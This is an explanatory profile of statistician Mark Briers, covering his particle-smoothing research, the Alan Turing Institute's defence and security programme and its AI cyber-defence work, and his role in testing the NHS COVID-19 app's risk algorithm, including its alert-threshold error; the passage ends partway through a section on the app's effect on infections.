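# Mark Briers on AI for defence and national security

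## Who is Mark Briers, and what is his technical background?

Mark Briers is a British statistician who has spent most of his career on data analysis for defence and security. From 2017 he directed the Defence and Security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national research centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. During the pandemic he was also lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app. He no longer runs the Turing programme and now works at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), a research organisation in Oxford.

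Much of what is called AI for defence and national security consists of drawing conclusions from imperfect data, such as radar returns, camera footage or network traffic logs. Briers came to this work from statistics. He specialises in estimating something hidden from a stream of noisy measurements, a problem engineers were already working on in the 1960s.

### Career

Briers was working in defence before he completed his PhD at Cambridge in 2007. CogX's *Mark Briers*, a speaker biography from his Turing years, puts his earlier time in the sector at over 16 years, which implies he started in about 2001. His Industrial Fellowship from the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851 helps explain the overlap. Fellows do a doctorate with a university and a business partner together, according to The Engineer's *Royal Commission announces Industrial Fellowships*.

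His biographies do not name his employer in those years, but two of his papers list QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. *Smoothing algorithms for state–space models* (Briers, Doucet and Maskell, 2010) gives his affiliations as Cambridge and QinetiQ's Malvern site. The UK Ministry of Defence funded part of that research. *Decentralized Predictive Sensor Allocation* (Ebden, Briers and Roberts), a conference paper from December 2008, lists him only at QinetiQ. So he was at QinetiQ in 2008, but the papers do not show that he spent all 16 years there.

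On 28 June 2017, the Turing announced Briers's appointment as strategic programme director for defence and security, along with a research partnership with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (Research Professional News, *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership*, 2017). He became Professor of Cyber Security in May 2019 while keeping his Turing post. *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute* (Jacob, 2019) describes the chair as a joint appointment meant to align the two institutions' work on AI for defence. Briers also taught master's students at Imperial College London and sat on the Council of the Royal Statistical Society.

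His biographies don't say when he left the Turing. He was still programme director in March 2021, and The Alan Turing Institute's *Programme Director, Defence and Security* dates the appointment of his successor, Tim Watson, to January 2022. The leadership has since changed again, and London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery* lists Jeffery as Co-Director of the programme, now called Defence and National Security.

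According to EIT's *Enterprise Operations* page, Briers led AI transformation across the telecoms company BT and then held an executive technology post at Royal Mail. The page gives no dates for either job. At EIT he is VP of Research Alliances for AI and Robotics, which means he manages research partnerships with universities and companies.

### Hidden states and noisy sensors

A navy tracking a distant ship has only sensor readings, any of which may be wrong, and the ship keeps moving. Statisticians describe this situation with a state-space model, in which a hidden quantity changes over time and an observer sees it only through noisy measurements. The model combines a rule for motion, $f(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, which gives the probability of each state at time $t$ given the state just before, with a rule for the sensor, $g(y_t \mid x_t)$, which gives the probability of each reading given the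 true state at that moment.

Filtering estimates where the ship is now from the readings so far, $p(x_t \mid y_{1:t})$, which is what an operator needs to point a camera. Smoothing estimates where the ship was at some earlier time $t$ from the whole record up to a final time $T$, $p(x_t \mid y_{1:T})$. An analyst reconstructing last night's movements should use smoothing, because readings from after midnight carry information about where the ship was before then.

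A small example shows the difference. A vessel is either moored or moving, with equal probability at the start. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A sensor reports the state correctly with probability 0.8, and its two readings are "moving", then "moored".

After the first reading, filtering multiplies the starting probability of each state by the chance of getting that reading in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for moving and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for moored. These add up to 0.50, so the probability of moving is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

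The second reading also provides evidence about the first step. If the vessel was moving at step one, a reading of "moored" at step two could arise in two ways: the vessel kept moving and the sensor was wrong (0.9 × 0.2), or it stopped and the sensor was right (0.1 × 0.8). These add up to 0.26. If the vessel was moored at step one, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Smoothing multiplies the filtered probability of each state at step one by the corresponding figure, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

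| State at step one | Prior | After the first reading (filtering) | Chance of the second reading | After both readings (smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Moored | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

One contradictory reading moves a fairly confident estimate most of the way back to 0.5. How far it moves depends on the assumed rule for motion. If the vessel keeps its state with probability 0.99, the smoothed estimate drops to 0.51; if that probability is 0.6, the smoothed estimate is 0.76. The readings are identical in all three cases, so an analyst with a poor model of how ships behave will get a precise but wrong answer.

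Live tracking also informs decisions about how to control the sensors, the subject of the 2008 conference paper. Ebden and his co-authors considered a network of cameras and other sensors that can rotate and zoom but observe nothing while they turn. In their opening example, a new target approaches fast from the east. Allocating sensors by proximity makes two of them turn, leaving two targets unwatched in the meantime. Their algorithm instead forecasts the targets' movements, assigns the new target to a third sensor and starts adjusting another for a later handover.

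### Sequential Monte Carlo

The sums are easy to do by hand when there are only two possible states. A real ship's position and velocity vary continuously, so the sums become integrals. The calculation has an exact solution only in special cases, chiefly when the state can take finitely many values, or when the motion and the sensor are linear and the noise follows a bell curve.

Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, replaces the integrals with a large number of weighted random guesses, called particles, each a hypothesis about the hidden state. At every step the algorithm moves each particle at random according to the rule for motion, then weights it by how well it accounts for the new reading. It then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. As the number of particles grows, the weighted particles converge on the true filtering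 distribution. In an overview of the field, Cappé, Godsill and Moulines trace the modern method to a 1993 paper by Gordon and colleagues and note that its early applications were in tracking and vision. A defence researcher of Briers's generation would have met the method through those applications.

Smoothing is harder. The algorithm can keep each particle's whole history and use the surviving particles to estimate past states, but every round of resampling drops some histories, and eventually all the survivors share one ancestor. The estimate of the distant past then rests on a single guess. Briers and his co-authors estimate that, with a reasonable number of particles, the histories are usable for less than 20 to 50 steps back.

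The usual remedy was forward–backward smoothing, which runs an ordinary particle filter and then works back through time, using later readings to reweight the old particles. It can't move particles or add new ones, so if the later readings point to a region where the forward pass left hardly any, that region stays sparsely covered.

### The two-filter smoother

The 2010 paper takes a different route. Two-filter smoothing runs one filter forwards from the start of the record and a separate one backwards from the end, and multiplies the results:

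$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:T}) \propto p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) \, p(y_{t:T} \mid x_t)$$

The first factor is the forward prediction of the state. The second, the backward information filter, is the probability of the present and all later readings given each possible value of the state. *Revisiting the Two-Filter Formula for Smoothing for State-Space Models* (2023) credits this formula to Mayne in 1966 and Fraser in 1967, with a later treatment by Kitagawa in 1994. Briers, Doucet and Maskell made the formula work with particles for general models.

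The obstacle is that the backward factor need not add up to one across the states. It is a probability distribution over readings, but the formula uses it as a function of the state. In the vessel example, the probability of both readings is 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208 if the vessel was moving at step one and 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 if it was moored, for a total of 0.356. With two states this does no harm, because one can rescale at the end.

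With a continuous state, the total may be infinite. For example, if the state includes a position on an unbounded line and the remaining readings measure only speed, every position fits those readings equally well, so the total over all positions is infinite. A set of weighted particles can represent only something with a finite total. Earlier researchers had run particle filters backwards anyway, and Briers and colleagues point out that the results are incorrect in such cases.

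They also found problems in cases where the total is finite. Some earlier schemes obtained the backward motion by solving the forward equation for the previous state. If a process halves its distance from zero on average at each step, solving its equation backwards doubles the distance at each step, so the particles move ever further from zero. But the process has a stable long-run spread, and the correct reverse description also halves the distance on average.

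Their repair is to multiply the backward factor by an artificial probability density $\gamma_t(x_t)$, chosen by the user, and to rescale:

$$\tilde p(x_t \mid y_{t:T}) \propto \gamma_t(x_t) \, p(y_{t:T} \mid x_t)$$

This is a proper probability distribution over the hidden state, so an ordinary particle filter can approximate it, running backwards in time. When the two passes meet, the algorithm divides the artificial density out again:

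$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:T}) \propto \frac{p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) \, \tilde p(x_t \mid y_{t:T})}{\gamma_t(x_t)}$$

In the vessel example, the choice of artificial density cancels out. If the density is arbitrarily set to 0.7 for moving and 0.3 for moored, the backward pass gives 0.77 and 0.23, which now add up to one. Dividing these by 0.7 and 0.3, multiplying each by the true prior of 0.5 and rescaling gives 0.58, the same answer as before.

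In exact arithmetic, any artificial density works if it is above zero wherever the backward factor is. With a finite number of particles, the choice matters a good deal, because the forward and backward particles have to land in roughly the same region. The natural choice is the true prior distribution of the state at each time, which Bresler had used in 1986, but nobody can compute it for most non-linear models. Briers and his co-authors recommend approximating it by simulating many paths from the rule for motion, without any readings, and fitting a mixture of bell curves to where they end up.

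They compared the method with forward–backward smoothing on a simulated series of 50 time steps, repeated 100 times. The test was awkward because the sensor measures only the square of the hidden quantity, so a reading alone doesn't show whether the quantity is positive or negative.

| Particles | Average error, forward–backward | Average error, two-filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.14 | 41.34 |
| 100 | 86.40 | 41.66 |
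| 500 | 81.12 | 43.56 |
| 1,000 | 83.36 | 39.73 |

The error roughly halves, and the two-filter smoother does better with 50 particles than the competing method does with 1,000. That is a large gain, but on a single one-dimensional problem. The results for the paper's three other applications, to a randomly diffusing quantity, financial volatility and seismic signals, also come from simulated data. We can't tell from these results how the smoother would perform on a military radar feed.

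The two-filter smoother has a different advantage in the diffusion case, where the rule for motion can't be evaluated exactly and has to be replaced by random estimates that are right on average. Forward–backward smoothing uses the rule in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction, and dividing by such an estimate introduces a bias. The two-filter smoother needs the rule only in the numerator. The paper describes it as the only practical algorithm for this class of models.

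Combining the passes means comparing every backward particle with every forward one, so 1,000 particles require a million comparisons at each time step, as in forward–backward smoothing. The paper describes a shortcut that makes the amount of computation proportional to the number of particles when the artificial density has thick enough tails.

Other researchers have used the method outside defence. *Bayesian smoothing of dipoles in Magneto-/Electro-encephalography* (2016) applies it to brain imaging, and *Efficient Particle Smoothing for Bayesian Inference in Dynamic Survival Models* (2018) applies it to the statistics of how long people or things last. *Particle rejuvenation of Rao-Blackwellized Sequential Monte Carlo smoothers* (2017) reports a weakness in the method, which is that its accuracy "relies heavily on a proper tuning" of the artificial density, and adopts a more flexible form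 of that density than Briers and his co-authors had advised. *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) still describes the backward filter as hard to approximate when the system is non-linear.

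## What did his defence programme do, and what did he say about AI in national security?

The Turing was working with the intelligence agencies two years before it had a defence programme for Briers to direct. In August 2015, days after the institute opened, GCHQ (2015) announced an agreement in principle to cooperate on training and research in data analysis. The agreement covered methods suited to open-access and commercial settings. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, explained in ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* that it would let his researchers work with the best people in the field.

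The partnership of June 2017 extended this to defence, with the Ministry of Defence joining GCHQ. According to Research Professional News, the participants also included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, and Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force. The partners' main subject was data-science methods, but they also declared an interest in intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust.

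Dstl had defence problems to solve and wanted to find out which of them university researchers could help with. The 2017 report gives little more than Joint Forces Command's name, so the command's aims are harder to establish.

The programme's aims had become broader by October 2021. *The Alan Turing Institute*, a job notice on the website of the Cambridge research centre C2D3, listed three aims, which were to help defence and security agencies keep people safe, to protect the privacy and security of citizens and companies, and to help societies around the world benefit from new technology. The first two can conflict, because an agency that looks for threats in communications data wants access to material that privacy technology is meant to protect. The notice doesn't explain how the programme handled such conflicts.

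### MI5's undisclosed part

The same notice lists the programme's government partners as GCHQ, Dstl and Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's technology organisation. It leaves out MI5, the UK's domestic security service, which had been working with the programme since 2017. The Turing and MI5 made this public only on 31 August 2022, after Briers's successor had been appointed. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they did so to allow "closer working" with the institute's academics. Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said the clues to threats now lie in ever more fragmented data, which suggests MI5 wanted help piecing scattered records together.

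The starting date is not certain, because the Alan Turing Institute (2024) describes its strategic partners as GCHQ, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence "and more recently MI5". "More recently" may refer to the public announcement, or MI5 may have had a smaller role at first.

The programme's published list of partners in 2021 omitted one of them, and the list of published projects may have similar gaps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, acknowledges in its *2020 Annual Review* (2020) that it cannot disclose all its work. A later call for doctoral students, The Alan Turing Institute's *Enrichment scheme focus research areas appendix* (2023), describes the defence programme only in outline "due to the nature of the research". Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy among the problems with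 British military AI in general.

The published projects are therefore the ones the partners were willing to publish, and there is no reason to think they are typical. A project that disappears from view may have failed, or it may have worked so well that an agency adopted it. Outsiders can assess the published papers, but they can't tell whether the programme made the agencies better at their jobs.

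### Projects with Dstl

One of the earliest public projects came out of a Data Study Group, a week-long event where researchers work on problems set by outside organisations. Dstl asked whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in software code, according to its article *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018). Dstl's technical lead, Glen Hart, called the event "a data-centric hackathon". About 70 researchers from UK universities attended, though the article doesn't give the number who worked on Dstl's problem.

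The usual approach to such a problem is to train a model on examples of flawed and sound code, then use it to flag suspicious passages in new code. Because most code is sound, false alarms can outnumber real flaws. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and a model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A programmer would then have to check 585 functions, of which only about 15% are flawed. Judging the project would require its detection and false alarm rates, but Dstl's article gives neither. It reports only that Dstl expected to apply the results in real situations.

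A second project studied whether machine learning and new sensors could detect substances such as anthrax and nerve agents on contaminated surfaces. Dstl and the Defence and Security Accelerator, a government body that funds defence research, supported the work. Dstl's *AI and data science* describes this approach as potentially safer and more efficient than current methods, but gives no figures for accuracy. The Turing published a final report on an "Anthrax and nerve agent detector". Altmetric, a service that tracks citations of research, dates the report to 11 February 2021.

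The programme also funded research on war. In slides for an event at Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute presented a project by Weisi Guo of Warwick and Alan Wilson of the Turing on whether algorithms could help predict and manage conflict.

### The research topics of 2019

In July 2019, Briers gave three examples of the programme's research at the time: security in the cloud, scalable MCMC and Arabic sentiment analysis. They appear in *Defence & Security at Turing*, the University of Exeter's notice for a seminar he gave there.

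MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a relative of the particle methods in his doctoral work. It estimates unknown quantities $\theta$, such as the normal rate of traffic between two computers, by wandering at random through their possible values. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new value $\theta'$. In the simplest version, it accepts the new value with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \; \frac{p(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta')}{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)}\right)$$

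where $p(\theta)$ describes what the analyst believed beforehand and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the data. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each region of values in proportion to its probability given the data.

The products run over every record, so each step uses the whole dataset. With ten million log entries, 100,000 steps require a trillion evaluations. Scalable versions reduce the computation, for example by using only a sample of the records at each step, but a careless shortcut makes the algorithm converge on the wrong answer. This was the topic closest to Briers's own research. An Imperial College London biography lists his interests as scalable Bayesian inference, sequential inference and anomaly detection.

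Sentiment analysis classifies texts by the attitude they express. Arabic is hard to classify this way because people online often write in regional dialects that differ much from the formal written language. The seminar notice doesn't identify whose texts the researchers were analysing, or which partner wanted the results.

### AI for cyber defence

The programme's work on cyber defence is much better documented, and Briers co-wrote some of it. In 2020, the Turing published a research roadmap on AI for active cyber defence, meaning defences automated well enough to cope with automated attacks. The NCSC and Dstl advised on it. The roadmap covered systems that monitor and repair networks, systems that help people plan their security, and AI agents that look for weaknesses before an enemy does. *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues,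 2021) updated two parts of the roadmap. Briers was the fourth of its six authors, so it presents their joint views.

The first part concerns reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Records from real networks make poor training data because they rarely show whether or when an attack took place, and they don't show what would have happened under a different defence. The group therefore proposed an abstract simulation of a company's network. Each device has a level of protection, some vulnerabilities and login credentials. A simulated attacker moves from device to device, gathering credentials, and wins by reaching a target such as the server that controls user accounts.

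The attacker has to discover the layout of the network along the way. The defender knows the layout but not which devices the attacker has already taken. That puts the defender in much the same position as the navy tracking a ship.

Dhir and colleagues explain why success at board games doesn't carry over easily to network defence. Chess players follow the same fixed rules, but a network intruder follows none and can change tactics at any point. In the game they describe, the defender can only delay a breach, and every protective measure makes the network less convenient for its users. A strategy learned against one kind of attacker may do badly against another. Dhir and colleagues suggest training agents against deliberate opposition instead of random noise, and measuring them against the best fixed strategy.

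The second part is causal inference, which separates what tends to happen when $X$ is observed to equal $x$, $p(y \mid x)$, from what would happen if someone set $X$ to $x$, $p(y \mid \text{do}(X = x))$. A defender choosing which activity to block needs the second quantity, but ordinary network logs provide the first.

Suppose half of all intruders are skilled. Skilled intruders spread across the network 80% of the time and steal data 60% of the time, while unskilled ones spread 20% of the time and steal data 10% of the time. Suppose also that, for either kind of intruder, spreading doesn't change the chance of theft.

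| Situation | Chance of data theft |
|---|---|
| Logs show the intruder spreading | 0.50 |
| Logs show no spreading | 0.20 |
| The defender blocks all spreading | 0.35 |

Blocking leaves the overall theft rate unchanged at 0.35, because the intruder's skill drives both activities. Someone using only the logs would wrongly expect blocking to cut theft from 0.50 to 0.20. Dhir and colleagues sketch one case with this structure, in which an attacker directly controls both movement through the network and the collection of data. In another, the malware's movement affects what it collects, so blocking would help. They wanted to learn which structure applies to the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts at the NCSC and Dstl had drawn one possible causal diagram of ATT&CK.

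None of this is useful until the defender notices the attack. The paper treats detection from a complete log as a smoothing problem, the kind Briers worked on in his 2010 paper.

The paper contains no test that could settle the question in its abstract of whether AI for active cyber defence is realistic or "currently mostly hype". It reports no detection rates and no comparison with existing defences. It calls for better simulated data and years of investment from government and industry. The UK government had funded the paper through the Turing partnership, so the call for investment was also a case for continuing that funding.

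Later work supports autonomous cyber defence as a research subject, but not as something close to deployment. In 2023, CSET and CETaS, policy centres at Georgetown University and the Turing, judged it a long-term ambition that was still years away. The programme continued to fund research on it after Briers left, with money from GCHQ, according to the acknowledgements in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024).

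### What he said about the opportunities

Briers's own public statements from his Turing years are short, and most are about what data science could offer. The Imperial notice is for an undated talk on data science in defence and security. It includes his Turing post but not his Cranfield chair, so the talk probably took place before May 2019. The abstract describes the sector as having "always been a data rich environment" and credits it with many advances published over the previous 30 years. Briers was to cover the main statistical and computing methods and the industry's research challenges, but the abstract doesn't list them.

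When Briers took up the Cranfield chair in May 2019, he said in the announcement reported by Jacob that he was excited to combine the two institutions' expertise to help solve problems in cyber security and modern slavery, and to keep the country secure. He didn't explain how AI would help with modern slavery.

The chair was also intended to help the two institutions reduce a shortage of data science and AI skills through teaching and research. Mark Richardson, a pro-vice-chancellor at Cranfield, described the shortage as national and international, but Briers's quoted remarks don't mention it. Briers was to divide his time between the Turing's London headquarters and Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham.

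According to the same announcement, Briers was due to open the National Security Science and Technology Forum, part of the Safeguarding Australia Summit in Canberra, on 9 May 2019 with a keynote on "Artificial Intelligence and Conflict". Only the title is on record, and it doesn't indicate his position on autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI.

The Exeter seminar on 16 July was partly a recruitment event. Briers was to describe the partners and their research and tell academics how they could get involved, with coffee and networking afterwards. CogX, a technology festival where he appeared, provides a biography of him but no title or date for a talk. According to the biography, he co-chaired the committee steering the Turing's scientific direction, so he had some influence outside the defence programme.

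### What he said about the risks

Briers's clearest warnings are in the 2021 cyber defence paper, which he co-wrote. He and his co-authors write that an attack controlled by AI could be "fast, flexible and adaptive" enough to overwhelm existing defences, which usually lag behind the attackers' technology. They also warn that AI systems are becoming targets themselves, as attackers interfere with their statistical models to make them misbehave. They expect these attacks to grow more sophisticated.

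They are similarly cautious about one of the defences they discuss, "benign worms", which are programs that travel around a network checking and protecting its devices. If a central agent controls the worms, an attacker who captures that agent gains a powerful tool. Making each worm independent reduces this risk, but the worms still have to prove their identity to every device, and an attacker could exploit that too. In all these cases a hostile person initiates the harm, and the main defence they propose against AI-enabled attack is more capable AI for defenders.

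After leaving the Turing, Briers spoke at greater length about another drawback of AI, its energy use. He discussed it as BT's director of data science and AI in *BT weighs AI's impact on sustainability goals*, an undated TM Forum Inform interview that cites figures up to December 2024. The interview was for the telecoms industry and doesn't cover national security.

He called AI a "massive net positive contributor" where it helps BT run its networks on less power. BT had used data analysis in shutting down its 3G network, and expected the shutdown to save 17.44 million kilowatt-hours a year. Software that switches off unneeded 4G capacity could save another 4.5 million.

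Briers was more guarded about generative AI. BT doesn't train large language models, and he thought running them would meaningfully affect an organisation's emissions only if millions of people used them at once. Cloud companies' data centres use most of the energy, so it counts towards BT's indirect emissions, which are hard to measure. He didn't think this excused BT, and compared ignoring those emissions to driving an electric car and ignoring the energy used to build it.

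His practical answer was to avoid depending on any one model. BT had built an internal platform that let its applications switch between models from several companies, and staff could keep comparing them on accuracy, tendency to make things up, energy use and cost. He argued that cost efficiency and energy efficiency are closely correlated, so improving one improves the other. That is plausible for a single task, but cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, so BT's total energy use could rise even if each query used less.

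## How did he test the NHS COVID-19 app's algorithm, and where did it fail?

Briers was lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app while he ran the Turing's defence programme. Little is public about how well the defence work performed, but the app's formula, test results and worst mistake are all on record. Briers also explained in papers and talks how he checked the algorithm, which millions of people used. Because the app is a statistical system for public health, it shows how he works but provides little evidence of what he thinks of military AI.

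The app warned people who had been near someone infected. Phones with the app exchanged anonymous codes with nearby phones over Bluetooth. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, other users' phones checked for encounters with that person and computed a risk score. If the score crossed a threshold, the app displayed an instruction to self-isolate.

Briers joined the project on secondment from the Turing, according to *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (Fraser, 2025), which the Oxford epidemiologist who proposed the app gave to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry. Briers's team worked out how to turn Bluetooth signals into distances and designed the app's data architecture. The first version, piloted on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, kept a record of contacts on a central server and relied on users to report symptoms. In June the government dropped it for a version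 built on Google and Apple's exposure notification system, which keeps the record on people's phones. Briers stayed on through the change, and the new version launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020.

### The risk score

Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020), in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*, set out the formula for the first app. The score for one encounter is its length multiplied by a weight for distance and a weight for infectiousness:

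$$r = \delta t \times \min\left(1, \frac{1}{d^2}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s + 0.3}{2.75}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\delta t$ is the time in minutes, $d$ is the distance in metres, and $s$ is the number of days since the infected person's symptoms began. The last term is a bell curve that peaks just before symptoms start. The formula also includes factors for the setting (indoors or outdoors) and the infected person's characteristics, but the team left both at 1.

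The national app still treated distance the same way. In the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), time within one metre counts in full, and time spent further away is divided by the square of the distance.

| Encounter | Weight for distance | Score before infectiousness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes within 1 m | 1 | 5.0 |
| 15 minutes at 2 m | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 30 minutes at 3 m | 1/9 | 3.3 |

A five-minute conversation at arm's length therefore counts as riskier than half an hour on the far side of a room. The NHS document uses a simpler rule, classing an encounter as high-risk if two people spend at least 15 minutes within two metres of each other.

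Briers and his co-authors used that rule to set the threshold at 1.83, the score for 15 minutes at two metres from someone three days into their symptoms (15 × 1/4 × 0.49). Fraser had wanted the app to learn the true risks from its first few weeks of data. He understood that officials chose to keep the 15-minute rule after consulting Public Health England, and he regards this as a missed opportunity to test the rule.

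The national app used steps instead of a curve for infectiousness. *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app*, a set of slides by Fraser, Kendall and colleagues, gives a weight of 2.5 from two days before symptoms to three days after, 1 from day four to day nine, and 0 otherwise. In the slides, the app scores each 30-minute window separately, whereas in the NHS document it adds up a whole day's encounters with the same person. Four hours spent three metres from someone would score 26.7 under daily addition, but at most 3.3 in any single window. The two documents may describe different versions of the app.

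Briers and his co-authors acknowledged that their score was a rule of thumb. Because it had no probability model behind it, it was hard to say what a score of 2 meant or how to correct the weights as data came in. They suggested treating the score as a count of chances to be infected. If $\nu$ is the probability of escaping infection per unit of score, the probability of infection at a score of $r$ is $1 - \nu^r$. With an illustrative $\nu$ of 0.99, a score of 10 means a 9.6% chance of infection and a score of 20 means 18.2%. They said a fully probabilistic model would be better. The team had built one by March 2021, but Briers's slides for a talk that month, *NHS COVID-19 app*, list it as "not (yet) used".

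### From Bluetooth to distance

The formula's accuracy depends on its estimate of distance, and Bluetooth was not designed to measure distance. A phone sampled the signal for about four seconds every 3.6 minutes on average. A phone in a back pocket sends a weaker signal than one held in the hand, and reflections from nearby surfaces distort the reading further.

As in the problem of the navy and the ship, the task is to estimate a hidden quantity, here the distance between two people. The slides describe a state-space model in which this distance varies randomly but tends to return to a typical value. The team estimated the distance with an unscented Kalman smoother.

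An ordinary Kalman filter represents the estimate of the hidden quantity as a bell curve and updates the curve with each reading. The calculation is exact only when the reading changes in proportion to the hidden quantity, but signal strength drops steeply with distance at first and then more slowly. The unscented version picks a few points on the bell curve, works out the reading each one should produce, and fits a new bell curve to the results.

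Suppose the current estimate is two metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre. A common choice is to use three points, at 1.13, 2 and 2.87 metres. In open space, the signal at those distances would be 1.1, 6.0 and 9.1 decibels weaker than at one metre. The algorithm gives the middle point two-thirds of the weight and predicts a loss of 5.7 decibels, with a standard deviation of 2.4. It then compares this prediction with the actual reading and adjusts its distance estimate. The smoother then works back through the encounter to revise the earlier distances.

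Sequential Monte Carlo, Briers's specialty, would have done the same job with thousands of random samples and without approximating everything with a bell curve, which would, at least in principle, have been more accurate. In a post for the Turing, he explained that it would have needed too much computation and that the team couldn't have verified it in the time available. Both reasons make sense for software that has to run on old phones. The unscented smoother they used instead also gives the same answer every time it gets the same readings, which makes a faulty result much easier to trace.

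### Simulations and field trials

The team tested the algorithm in simulations first and then on people. The March 2021 slides list trials on a bus, in a pub, in an office, at a conference and at an outdoor barbecue. Up to 20 people took part, carrying different phones in different ways. The simulations agreed with the field results. The algorithm generally did worse indoors, where the virus spreads more easily, than outdoors. Briers's team had shown that a phone could detect whether it was indoors, but privacy rules prevented them from including this in the score.

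Briers summarised performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk encounter scores higher than a randomly chosen lower-risk one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three high-risk encounters score 300, 240 and 150, and three low-risk ones score 200, 100 and 60, the high-risk encounter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

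Briers's Turing post reports a rise from about 0.72 to about 0.85, which means the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by nearly half, from about 28% to about 15%. *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025) also gives 0.85, in a passage that Briers helped to prepare. Thompson, who managed the app at its launch, calls that level "excellent".

It is a good result for Bluetooth, but "high-risk" in these trials described how close people were and for how long. Nobody was infected, so the trials could show only that the app recognised the encounters it was designed to recognise. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't determine how many people get an alert.

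### The threshold error

When the national app launched, it began taking infectiousness into account. The alert threshold was supposed to fall from 900 to 180 to allow for this, but it wasn't changed. Two officials responsible for the app, Sidhu and Appleton (2020), disclosed the lapse five weeks later, on 29 October, in a post on the government's health technology blog about an upgrade to the app. The upgrade set the threshold at 120, lower than originally planned because the distance estimates had improved.

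Neither the post nor the published algorithm gives units for these numbers, but they make sense as seconds. The first app's threshold of 1.83 minutes is 110 seconds, close to the 120 used in October. If the units are seconds and the infectiousness factor is 1, a threshold of 900 required 15 minutes within one metre or an hour at two metres. An encounter that just met the official definition of high risk, 15 minutes at two metres, would have scored 225, too low to trigger an alert.

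The six encounters above, if their scores are on the app's scale, show why a good AUC was no protection.

| Threshold | High-risk encounters alerted | Low-risk encounters alerted |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 180 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 120 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The AUC is 0.89 in every row. Someone could catch the error only by checking the live settings or comparing the number of alerts with the number the team expected.

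The error came to light when developers tried to make the app more accurate for exposures beyond one metre, according to KnowTechie's *The COVID-19 tracing app in the UK didn’t actually work*. A government source told the Times that "shockingly low" numbers of users had received warnings. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* repeats that remark and says thousands of people should have had an alert. Officials wouldn't tell the Times how many users the app had told to isolate, so that estimate is hard to check.

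It is clear which institution was responsible for the failure, but not which team or person. Ripley (2020), in *City researchers*, notes that the failure was attributed to the Department of Health and Social Care, which ran the app. Sidhu and Appleton don't say who should have changed the setting. Thompson describes an organisation of 185 people, with separate teams for optimising the distance algorithm, assuring quality, approving features and managing releases. He places Briers's work in the first. Setting a threshold is not clearly the job of any one team, since scientists choose it and engineers install it. None of these accounts blames Briers, though as lead scientist he had good reason to ask why so few alerts were going out.

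His only quoted comment at the time is in the government's press release for the upgrade, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, where he said the greater accuracy meant "those most at risk will be notified to self-isolate". The release justifies the lower threshold by citing rising infections and does not mention the missed change.

In his 2025 statement, Fraser instead said that the threshold was very high in the first month "as a safety measure", because the app was new. Sidhu and Appleton's account of the launch is more convincing because they wrote it within weeks, it gives the value the team had planned to use, and it was embarrassing to publish. Both accounts could be true if 900 began as a cautious setting for the trials and then stayed in place by mistake.

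### "Ghost" notifications

Meanwhile, whenever the app checked an encounter with an infected person, Google and Apple's software displayed an alarming warning of "possible exposure", even if the app then judged the risk to be low. People who opened the app found nothing about the warning. From 13 October the app sent a follow-up message telling them they didn't need to do anything, and the upgrade of 29 October stopped the warnings.

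The boss of Zühlke's UK business, which helped build the app, had described these messages as near misses. Medical Device Network pointed out that many of them may have been about genuine contacts, because the threshold was set wrongly. If so, the follow-up message falsely reassured some people the app should have told to isolate.

### Did the app reduce infections?

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated the app's effect up to the end of 2020 in a *Nature* paper whose results Fraser reports in his statement. In the first of two methods, they used a model to estimate how many onward infections isolation had prevented, based on the number of alerts and the share of alerted people who turned out to be infected, about 6%.

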